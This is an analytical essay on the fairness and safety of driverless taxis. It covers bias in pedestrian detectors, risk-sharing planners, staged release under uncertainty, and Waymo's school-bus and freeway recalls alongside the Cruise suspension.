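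Driving faster saves the passenger time but puts pedestrians at greater risk. A taxi that passes a quarter of a mile of parked cars at 25 mph instead of 20 delivers its passenger nine seconds sooner, but on a dry road it needs about 4 metres more to stop if a child runs out. Companies don't publish how much weight they give to passengers' time when they set such speeds, so outsiders can only guess.

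Developers also choose where to drive. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents between robotaxis and the San Francisco Fire Department, including a collision with a fire engine, happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district downtown. They take this as a sign that companies may be putting too much of the risk of testing on vulnerable people. It might be, but the Tenderloin also has some of the busiest emergency services in the country. If 15 per cent of the city's emergency calls came from there, we would expect about 11 of the 74 incidents there even if robotaxis drove evenly across the city. Telling the two explanations apart would require the number of robotaxi miles and emergency calls in each district.

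Robotaxis could also shift risk by drawing riders from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Suppose a bus passenger faces a tenth of the risk per mile that someone in a human-driven car does, and a robotaxi causes half as many deaths per mile as a human driver. If every robotaxi mile carried a rider, total deaths would rise only if more than 56 per cent of riders came from buses, with the rest giving up their own cars. If the taxis drove empty as often as Waymo's do in California, the threshold would be between 4 and 5 per cent.

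Koopman and Widen add that public transport could lose funding if it loses passengers to robotaxis. People who could not afford a robotaxi might then wait longer for a bus or walk along a busy road instead. Testing this forecast would require surveys of how robotaxi riders would otherwise have travelled, and figures on bus services before and after robotaxis arrived.

### Stopped cars and fire crews

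The best-documented transfer of risk is from the car's occupants to people who need an ambulance or a fire engine. Mission Local (2023) reported that by 8 August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its crews or equipment, most of them since May. The count had risen to 74 by the end of August. In June the department had renamed the form it used for these cases from "Unusual Occurrence" to "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

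Some driverless cars drove through emergency tape. In a recording in KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023), a police officer describes a Waymo inching towards a fire hose that crews had just filled with water. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told a meeting that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles" and that her crews could not watch a car while they had ladders to put up.

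Nobody has proved that any of these cases led to an injury. The counts depend on busy crews filling in a form, so the true number could be higher. They don't include a rate per mile or per emergency call, or a comparison with human drivers, who also block fire engines.

The power cut of 20 December 2025 provides firmer evidence of delay. A fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two of those. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

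The state's Public Utilities Commission later asked operators and others how the stoppages had affected emergency crews. SFMTA (2026), the city's transport agency, replied for itself and the city's fire and emergency departments. A patient who dies because an ambulance was late counts as a medical death, so a fleet could harm people this way for years without its injury rate changing. Regulators would need to require a log of every delay, with its length and what the crew was responding to.

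### Whom the cameras miss

Risk can shift from one group of road users to another without anyone choosing it. For example, if a car's software detects children less reliably than adults, the car will protect children less well.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors that any researcher can download. They used 8,311 street photographs from four public datasets and labelled the people in them by age and sex. In one dataset, from the US, they could also compare skin tones. The figures below are averages across the eight detectors, from the revised version of the study.

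| Group | Share missed | People labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 591 |
| Adults | 23.8% | 19,524 |
| Women and girls | 21.5% | 7,265 |
| Men and boys | 20.3% | 8,805 |
| People with darker skin | 29.7% | 789 |
| People with lighter skin | 30.2% | 2,724 |

Detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The averages understate the relative gap because they include some poor detectors. The two best detectors missed about 5 per cent of adults but 26 per cent of children, a rate five times as high. At night the average detector missed 63 per cent of children, though the night photographs included only 71 children.

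Older detectors had the same weakness. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all of the 24 best methods it tested missed children more often than adults. Its suggested causes are that children are smaller, run and bend down more, and appear in few training photographs, partly because they are at school when the camera cars drive past.

The evidence on skin tone has changed. A 2019 study found that detection was about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin, according to Planetizen's *Study* (2019). The first version of a study by Li and colleagues put the gap at 7.5 points, the figure that reached the headlines, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*. In the revised version, the average gap disappeared, and three of the eight detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly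 more often, by 2 to 4 points.

This does not prove that the detectors treat everyone alike. For ALFNet, one of the weaker detectors, the sample is consistent with anything from 2.5 points fewer misses for people with darker skin to 5.4 points more. But the 7.5-point figure is a result that its authors no longer report. There was no significant gap between women and men overall, but at night the detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men, a significant difference.

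*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) also found differences by posture when it tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who stood side-on to the camera, as someone crossing the road does to an approaching car, and people whose lower body was hidden. When the left ankle was hidden, the miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher for ALFNet, but only 9 points higher for the best detector. A child stepping out between parked cars is small, side-on and half hidden, so these weaknesses may combine.

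For wheelchair users, the main problem is a lack of data. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2022) describe people with mobility aids as rare or absent in the common datasets. They photographed 34 able-bodied volunteers using wheelchairs, walking frames, crutches and canes at a campus crossroads. *PMMA* (2026) offers more than 28,000 images in nine categories, all from a university car park in Montreal. Sharma, Hade and Tian collected public images of children, elderly people and people with disabilities for *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*. Developers can use such collections to look for gaps, but images of volunteers in a car park are a poor substitute for images of wheelchair users on dark, wet streets.

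Human drivers set a low standard for the safety of wheelchair users. Bloomberg (2015) reported on a Georgetown University study in which pedestrians in wheelchairs were a third more likely to die in road accidents than the general public. In more than three-quarters of the crashes, there was no record that the driver had braked or steered to avoid them. A self-driving car could detect wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians and still be safer for them than a human driver, but it would protect them less well than other pedestrians even though they most need the improvement.

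### Do the gaps apply to real robotaxis?

None of these tests involved a commercial self-driving car. Jie Zhang, who worked on *Bias Behind the Wheel*, argued in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their software has the same problems. That is too confident, because the tests used single photographs, whereas a car records many images of each person as it approaches. The tests also counted a detection as a miss if the software drew its box too far from the person's outline, but a car might still brake in response to a badly drawn box.

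More images help only if the misses are unrelated. If a detector missed a child in 44 per cent of images at random, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 4,000, but real misses can persist from one image to the next. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Koopman explains that when his team found a problem with yellow clothing, the software overlooked people throughout long stretches of video.

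Lidar and radar should remove some of the gaps. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less, and it measures shape rather than colour. But a child 1.2 metres tall has about half the visible area of a 1.7-metre adult with the same proportions, so lidar gets about half as many laser points back from the child at the same distance. The gap for children may shrink but not disappear.

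Software that interprets laser readings also depends on its training examples. The detector in *DROW* (2016), a robotics study, recognised wheelchairs well from laser scans but often mistook walking frames for wheelchairs, perhaps because its training data contained far more wheelchairs. This error would matter little for a car, which should stop for either. Camera-based detectors can have similar problems. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites earlier work in which unbalanced data made detectors that combined ordinary and thermal cameras generalise poorly.

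Crash records are not yet enough to answer the question, because the seven crashes in which Waymo's cars injured pedestrians are too few to compare children with adults. Developers could answer it now by publishing how far away their cars first detect children, adults and wheelchair users on a test track, by day and by night. Detection distance is a better measure than the share of people missed in photographs, because it shows directly whether the car has room to stop.

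A car can also detect a pedestrian and still treat her worse than others. Human drivers yield to pedestrians at different rates depending on the pedestrian's race and gender, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* warns that language models that make driving decisions can acquire the same bias. Better sensors would not correct it. To detect it, a developer would have to stage the same crossing many times with different people and compare how often the car yields.

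### Trolley cases and ordinary streets

Public debate about fairness in self-driving cars has often concentrated on a much rarer situation, modelled on the trolley case. In that case, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, the question is whether the software should hit one pedestrian to save several, or sacrifice a passenger to save a pedestrian. The Moral Machine, an online poll run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put such choices to millions of people and varied the victims' characteristics, so that a respondent might have to choose between a grandmother and a child.

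Koopman and the other members of the 2021 discussion, two computer scientists and a lawyer, agree that trolley cases are the wrong ones to focus on. In a trolley case, the car knows exactly who is present and what each manoeuvre will do to them. A real car has only probabilities, and very few of the situations it could face have just two possible outcomes, both fatal. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the computer scientists, points out that learner drivers are taught a better answer, which is to slow down when entering a narrow street in case something appears. He calls these earlier moments "upstream decision points". The developer has usually made the important decision, how fast the car should go, before the car has to choose whom to hit.

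Ordinary choices also affect far more people. If each of Waymo's roughly 500,000 weekly rides passes ten people at close range, the fleet makes about 5 million close passes a week. Moving the cars slightly closer to the kerb might raise the chance of a serious injury by only 1 in 100 million per pass, too little for any passenger or pedestrian to notice. Across the fleet, it would cause about one more serious injury every 20 weeks.

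Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists about one such choice. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting when the car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The specialists consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the traffic rule, which they weighed along with efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. A developer makes this decision for every car in the fleet, rather than once on one road as a human driver does, so the developer's rule should depend on how far ahead the car can see and how much room the cyclist has, and should give very little weight to the passenger's meeting.

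The German ethics commission of 2017 said that in the rare case of an unavoidable crash, the software must not choose between victims by personal features such as age or gender, or sacrifice people who are not involved in the danger. German law gives human life priority over other interests when some harm is inevitable.

This rule is right on practical as well as moral grounds. Koopman considers software that gives hospital staff a higher value but recognises only those in scrubs, which would lead people to wear scrubs when they cross the road.

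The rule still allows a car to use age to predict what someone will do. A child at the kerb is more likely to run out than an adult, and a car that slows down for her for that reason is not judging what her life is worth. The rule also allows developers to label test photographs by age or skin tone, and without such labels nobody would know that detectors miss more children than adults.

### A planner that shares out risk

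*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents software for dividing risk fairly among people on the road. As the car drives, the software repeatedly generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. It estimates the risk each path poses to every person nearby, then picks the path with the best overall score.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, with a spread of uncertainty around the likeliest route. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed:

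Δv = M/(m + M) · √(v² + u² − 2vu·cos α)

Here m is the mass of the person, including any vehicle, M is the mass of the other party, v and u are their speeds, and α is the angle between their directions. If a taxi weighing 2,000 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 70 kg at 20 mph, the pedestrian's speed changes by 19.3 mph and the taxi's by 0.7 mph. The planner converts each change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1, using curves fitted to US crash records of serious injuries. It uses separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, and does not use age, gender or any other personal characteristic.

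The planner first sets aside any path on which someone's risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists would be too risky, so the car stays behind them. The planner then compares the remaining paths on risk, comfort and progress. If no acceptable path exists, it may use one that exceeds the limit, and it compares those paths on risk alone.

Four principles determine the risk part of the cost:

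- Total risk: the average risk to everyone should be low.
- Equality: the differences between people's risks should be small.
- The worst-off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility: a person's risk counts for somewhat less if that person created it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers carry a little responsibility simply for bringing a heavy, fast machine onto the road.

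Suppose the taxi can either pass a cyclist closely or swing wide and come nearer to oncoming traffic. The table gives invented risks per million passes and applies only the first two principles, weighted equally.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Wide | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

A planner that minimised total risk or protected only its passenger would pass closely. If the planner also considers how equally risk is shared, the car leaves more room when it passes. This raises the total risk slightly, but the passenger, who benefits from overtaking, bears a fairer share of it.

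Giving weight to equality can also lead the planner to choose a path that is worse for everybody. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 1 and 5, and another gives them 6 and 6. The first is better for both, but its cost is 7 (an average risk of 3 plus a difference of 4), while the second's is 6 (an average of 6 and no difference). The planner would choose the second unless another principle prevented it. To avoid this, the weight on equality must be no more than half the weight on average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations.

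One study compared an ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Each planner drove through 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. The comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was about the same. They still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

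The result is promising because it suggests that a car may be able to protect pedestrians without adding much risk for its passengers. But the experimenters scored the planners using the same risk estimates that the ethical planner was built to reduce, which gave it an advantage. Collisions in the simulator were a more independent test, and they broadly confirmed the risk results, except that the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to other road users. There were few accidents to compare. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the experiment left out the responsibility principle.

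The principle that the safety of people who break the rules should count for less needs the most caution. A child who runs into the road is breaking a rule, so the planner would give her safety a little less weight, and it could not make an exception for her because it does not take age into account. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life. They never reduce anyone's weight to zero. It would be simpler to reduce the weight only for people in vehicles.

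Geisslinger and colleagues also leave the main ethical decisions open, because they do not specify the planner's weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They want all road users to agree on these values, but they also consider it important to let individual users choose. These aims conflict. A passenger may reasonably choose a smoother ride, but should have no say in how much a cyclist's safety counts.

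Capping the risk of each manoeuvre is not enough either, because total harm grows with the number of manoeuvres. A cap of one serious injury per million passes would allow five serious injuries a week if the fleet made 5 million passes a week. Whoever sets the cap has to start from the total harm the fleet is allowed to cause and divide it by the number of manoeuvres.

The planner can protect only people the car has detected, however carefully someone chooses these numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues' simplified model includes uncertainty about where people will go, but not about whether the car has detected them. If the cameras missed a child, the planner would leave her out of the average, the differences and the greatest possible harm, and would choose its path as if she were not there.

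## How sure one must be before release, and when to withdraw trust

Before release, a developer can only estimate how often its cars will fail to detect a child behind a parked van. Whether to release them depends on both how low the estimate is and how sure the developer can be of it.

### The same expected risk, with and without doubt

Suppose that one car is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and everybody knows it. A second car has an 80 per cent chance of being half as dangerous as human drivers and a 20 per cent chance of being three times as dangerous. Counting human drivers as 1, its expected risk is

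0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1

On average, the two cars are equally dangerous. Replacing human driving with the first car would not change safety. The second might halve the number of crashes or triple it, and a small trial can show which.

If human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles, they would have 6 over a pilot of two million miles. The second car would average 3 if it is the good version and 18 if it is the bad one. If the developer promises to stop the pilot at the ninth crash, it will wrongly stop a good car in 0.4 per cent of pilots and fail to stop a bad one in 0.7 per cent. A bad car will typically reach its ninth crash after about a million miles.

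Suppose that full service means 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers would have 600 injury crashes. The table shows how the number of crashes, including those in the pilot, would change with the second car.

| Decision | If the car is good (80%) | If the car is bad (20%) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service at once | 300 fewer | 1,200 more | None |
| Full service only after a successful pilot | About 300 fewer | About 15 more | Almost 240 fewer |

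About six of the 15 extra crashes occur during the pilot, and the rest are an allowance for bad cars that pass it by luck. With a pilot, the uncertain car is a better prospect than a car known to be average, but only if the developer acts on the result.

The confidence needed therefore depends on the size of the release. Eighty per cent confidence was enough to start this pilot, but it would be far too low for full service. If the pilot ended with five crashes, the chance that the car is the bad version would fall to about 1 in 1,700.

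Real cars have more than two possible levels of risk. A car 20 per cent worse than human drivers would pass this pilot about 70 per cent of the time. Over 200 million miles, it would have about 720 injury crashes where human drivers would have 600, a gap too large to blame on chance. This is the reason for releasing cars in stages. Each stage exposes more people than the last but can also reveal smaller faults, and by then the developer should have ruled out the larger ones.

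A pilot this small shows almost nothing about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.02 over the same distance.

### RAND's argument against waiting

Staged release takes time, and people die in ordinary traffic in the meantime. Kalra and Groves made this point in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report that estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect cars.

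The fleet from earlier illustrates the argument. It drives a billion miles a year in place of human drivers who would cause 12 deaths. Suppose the developer could release a car today that is 20 per cent safer, with 9.6 deaths a year, or wait ten years for one that is 90 per cent safer. Waiting would lead to 24 more deaths over the ten years. If releasing the first car now would provide enough road experience to produce the better one in five years, waiting the full ten would lead to 66 more deaths.

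Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that Kalra and Groves's RAND report assumed the cars' safety was known on the day of release. The report explored uncertainty only about how much the cars would improve afterwards.

Whether releasing the cars saves lives can depend on whether a bad fleet would be withdrawn. Suppose human drivers would cause 12 deaths a year and the developer expects its cars to cause 9.6, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the cars would cause 36. If the cars stay on the road for ten years without being withdrawn or improved, releasing them leads to 2.4 more deaths on average than waiting. If a bad fleet is withdrawn after its first year, releasing the cars saves 19 lives on average. A year would be long enough to notice the problem, because 36 deaths is far more than the expected 9.6.

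Kalra and Groves have a strong argument against demanding perfection from a car that people know drives better than humans. Their argument doesn't justify releasing a car whose safety is in doubt, unless somebody is watching it closely and is prepared to take it off the road.

### Positive Trust Balance

Koopman and Wagner don't want to wait for certainty either. They describe a circular problem in which a car is too uncertain to deploy at scale, but only deployment at scale can remove the uncertainty. Traditional safety engineering assumes that when the first unit is released, the design is already safe enough for the whole production run and will need no changes apart from recalls. Koopman and Wagner doubt that anyone can support this assumption for a car that relies on machine learning.

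Passing a driving test would not be enough to show that a self-driving car is ready for release. When examiners test people, they also rely on a minimum age, a period of supervised practice and society's long experience of how people's abilities develop, none of which applies to software.

Koopman and Wagner call their four-part alternative Positive Trust Balance. The developer may release the car once it has good evidence that the expected risk is acceptable, even if it can't yet rule out unacceptable risk. In return, the developer takes on a stricter duty to learn from how the car performs in service and correct any problems it finds.

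The first is as much testing and analysis as is practicable. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving to build the simulations from, and 10 million miles of road tests to check them. Even with this much testing, a hazard that occurs on average once per 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the road tests.

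The second is engineering rigour, because a clean test result means less if the work behind it was careless. A team might train a neural network on situations it had set aside for testing, either by mistake or to save time. The network would then do well because it had already seen the test situations.

Third, Koopman and Wagner think a developer has to learn from cars in service by investigating near misses instead of waiting for several fatal crashes. If the car in the pilot has 100 near misses for every injury crash, 20,000 miles of driving would produce about 3 near misses from a good car and 18 from a bad one. Those counts would distinguish the two cars as clearly as the injury count did after two million miles, with far less harm. This works only if near misses and injuries have the same causes.

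The last part is safety culture, which mostly means resisting convenient excuses. A developer with a good safety culture does not set a low standard for release in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. It also does not skip well-established practices for ordinary software just because the best practices for machine learning are not yet settled.

### Who carries the risk in the meantime

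The people who live where the pilot takes place carry most of the risk. They suffer about six extra injury crashes before the pilot stops if the car turns out to be bad. If it turns out to be good, people in every city that later gets the cars benefit from what the pilot showed, and the developer earns the revenue. Koopman and Wagner say that a risk target should consider whether vulnerable road users face more risk, but they do not discuss how to share the risk of testing the cars.

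The requirement that the expected risk be acceptable gives residents some protection. In the example, people on the pilot's streets face the same average risk as before, so nobody is asking them to accept more danger for others' sake. If the chance of the bad version were 50 per cent, the expected risk would be 1.75 times that of human drivers. The residents would then be test subjects, and the developer should keep supervisors in the cars. Even at 20 per cent, it would be unfair to run every company's pilot in the same few districts.

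The arrangement fails if the developer ignores the feedback. A company that has spent heavily on launching a service can always find a reason to treat the latest crash as a special case. Koopman and Wagner rely on safety culture to prevent this, but outsiders can hardly inspect a company's culture, and people inside the company may overestimate how good it is. Outsiders can, however, check whether the company followed a rule it published in advance.

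### A claim, a threshold and a response

Safety performance indicators, which UL 4600 defines, can provide such a rule. Each one is a measurement in service that shows whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. Some count harm that has already happened, while others give warning of harm to come. An indicator is of most use if the developer decides beforehand what number would be too high and what it will do then. Here are three invented examples:

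| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped until a school bus turns off its red lights | Illegal passes per 10,000 stopped buses | More than 1 | Keep cars away from bus stops at loading times until a fix passes its tests |
| The car does not enter closed freeway lanes | Entries into closed lanes | 2 in a month | Suspend freeway rides |
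| Remote assistants describe the scene correctly | Share of answers that a second reviewer rejects | 1 in 1,000 | Require two assistants to agree |

Suppose the cars meet 2,000 stopped buses a week. A fleet that just met the first threshold would illegally pass one bus every five weeks on average. A single illegal pass would be weak evidence of a problem, but two in the same week would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

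Measuring how often self-driving cars commit violations around school buses requires a count of the stopped buses they meet as well as a count of the violations. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. It also asked what processes could lead the company to ground its fleet or restrict where it operated.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

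According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars' fault around school buses came from two reasonable features that combined badly. The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, it changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

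Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In Atlanta, a car came out of a side street, drove across the front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of this incident. By then Waymo's engineers were studying a rise in illegal passes, and they traced the cause that month. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. It reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November.

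So far this is close to what Koopman and Wagner ask for. Nobody had been hurt, and a company that looked only at crashes would have missed the problem. Waymo found it by watching for violations and deployed a correction in about six weeks.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo dated 20 November, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. Five of these violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the cars' software. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed further updates and could guarantee that its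 cars would obey the law.

Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those hours or planned to. Waymo had not stopped, and CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the district said the company "refused to cease operations."

Waymo had some reason to refuse in November. The district asked it to give up more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and to make a guarantee that no driver could make. The five later violations also proved little about the correction, because some may have involved cars that did not have it yet.

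This defence became much weaker on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the correction. A Waymo passed an Austin bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). The incident brought Waymo's citations in Austin to 20. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault it corrected, so at least eight of those in Austin fell outside that explanation.

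A limited pause with a clear end would have been reasonable at that point. By the formula used earlier for miles without a death, a test in which the cars met about 3,000 stopped buses in a row without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence that they illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, according to Education Week (2026). If even a quarter of those buses were stopped with their lights flashing, the test would have taken weeks. Cars with supervisors could have run it, so that the children at the bus stops did not bear the risk.

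### After the recall

On 5 December Waymo announced a recall. It said that the recent corrections were good enough and that it would not suspend service, though the district had asked it to, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 cars but changed nothing in them, because its remedy was a correction they had all received by 17 November. It did put the fault on public record and give NHTSA something to hold the company to.

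The violations continued. Austin's count stood at 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One was the case in which a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped car that there was no school bus with active signals. Another violation followed two days later, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs, as the NTSB noted. The remote assistant's mistake was unrelated to the fault that Waymo had corrected, so correcting that fault was not enough to ensure that the cars would stay stopped for school buses.

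Waymo also worked on the problem with the district, and in December it collected data on how the buses appear to its cars' sensors. The district's police were still unhappy. An officer named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning".

His comparison is hard to test without knowing how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses. Waymo claimed that its corrected cars did better around school buses than human drivers. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo's 19 were about 0.3 per cent of that. Its cars did better than average only if they met more than 0.3 per cent of the stopped buses that drivers in Austin met.

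On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which every car had the correction. This shows that the problem outlasted the remedy. The remedy may still have made a difference, because the later incidents may have had other causes and the later period may have been longer than the earlier one.

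According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence than it may seem, because the period includes roughly 20 weeks of school. If the cars had still been getting one citation a month, the chance of none in that time would be less than 1 per cent.

However, a citation requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby, and a school district that sends tickets. The first violation that Waymo found in 2025 did not lead to a citation. The company should know from its own monitoring how many stopped buses its cars have encountered since March and how many they passed illegally. Those two counts would be much better evidence than a lack of tickets.

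### Freeways in California

Waymo was more cautious about its freeway problem, at least at first. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. A company safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). The company then changed the software, issued a recall in June and returned to freeways in July.

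On 5 November, three self-driving cars entered a closed part of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

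California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November. The company may not operate or test driverless cars on the state's freeways until it shows that it has corrected the deficiencies, a department spokesman told the Associated Press (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, it stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in every other market, but kept testing there with people behind the wheel.

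Waymo said that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is doubtful, because three cars running the same software entered the same closure. In earlier disputes, Waymo has also cited its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence of safety on the streets where the data were collected, but the figure excludes freeways, so it can't show that the cars are safe there.

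For the same reason, the department was right to let the cars keep driving on surface streets. It makes sense to withdraw trust from one part of the operational design domain when the evidence against the cars comes from that part. A car that fails to recognise a closed freeway lane might also miss a closed city street, but it would enter at a lower speed and have more room to stop.

### The Cruise case

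California gave Cruise a permit to charge for its driverless service in September 2021, on the same day that Waymo received its permit (California DMV, 2021). One of Cruise's cars later dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Cruise might have corrected the car's behaviour with new software and operated under a restriction while it tested the change. But its first account to officials left out the dragging, and in October 2023 the state suspended its driverless permits altogether.

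The pilot from the start of this section illustrates why the harsher response to Cruise is justified. If a company reported only one injury crash in six, a bad car with 18 crashes would appear to have 3, the same as a good one, and nobody could learn anything from the pilot. A dangerous fault is a reason to distrust one part of a car's behaviour, but concealment makes every number the company has supplied doubtful, including those about conditions in which its cars may be safe.

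### When trust should fall

We often learn little about a car's safety from an ordinary crash. Even the good car in the pilot would have about three injury crashes, so its third is no reason for alarm. Nor is a near miss that the company finds, reports and deals with. If regulators punished companies for reporting near misses, companies would soon report fewer of them, even though just as many were happening.

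A failure after a fix is much more informative. Suppose people are 80 per cent confident that a fix works. If it does, there is a 5 per cent chance of another violation within a month from some other cause, and if it doesn't, the chance is 90 per cent. A single violation in that month should lower their confidence to 18 per cent. It should also make them less confident in the company's next fix. Waymo's school-bus fix of November 2025 and its freeway fix of June 2026 were both followed by more failures of the same general kind, so people should start out less than 80 per cent confident in its next one.

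Trust should also fall when an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false, even if no one gets hurt. The mistaken answer in Austin undermined the assumption that a remote assistant can reliably interpret the scene. If the developer also relies on that assumption when a police officer is directing traffic, it has to recheck that part of the case. Trust should fall in every part of the case that depends on the false assumption, but a false assumption about remote assistants gives no reason to doubt the brakes.

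Regaining trust takes evidence from the conditions in which the cars failed. In late November Waymo was still developing a remedy for cars entering closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Suppose the whole fleet had been entering such lanes twice a week. If nothing had changed, a supervised fleet doing a tenth of the freeway driving would enter one about every five weeks, so it would need about 15 weeks without an entry to give 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo could gather this evidence sooner by sending the supervised cars past known construction zones every night.

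## Who must prove safety and who answers for harm

California's freeway ban put the burden of proof on Waymo, which loses business until it shows that it has fixed its cars. When a regulator instead has to prove that a car is dangerous, the car keeps driving in the meantime, and the people around it bear the risk. After a crash, the injured person usually has the burden of proof and may have to show why a company's software failed.

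### One taxi in four cities

Suppose a company has built a driverless taxi without a steering wheel or pedals and wants to sell rides in Hamburg, Birmingham, Austin and San Francisco.

In Hamburg the taxi needs type approval, which means the company must satisfy a public authority before it puts any cars on the market. The authority examines the company's safety analysis, audits how it manages safety and tests the car. German law also requires approval for the area where the taxi will drive, and a technical supervisor who can deactivate it remotely. Nolte and colleagues point out that this system has its own drawbacks, because legislators must write the rules before the technology reaches the market, and the authority needs enough expertise to apply them.

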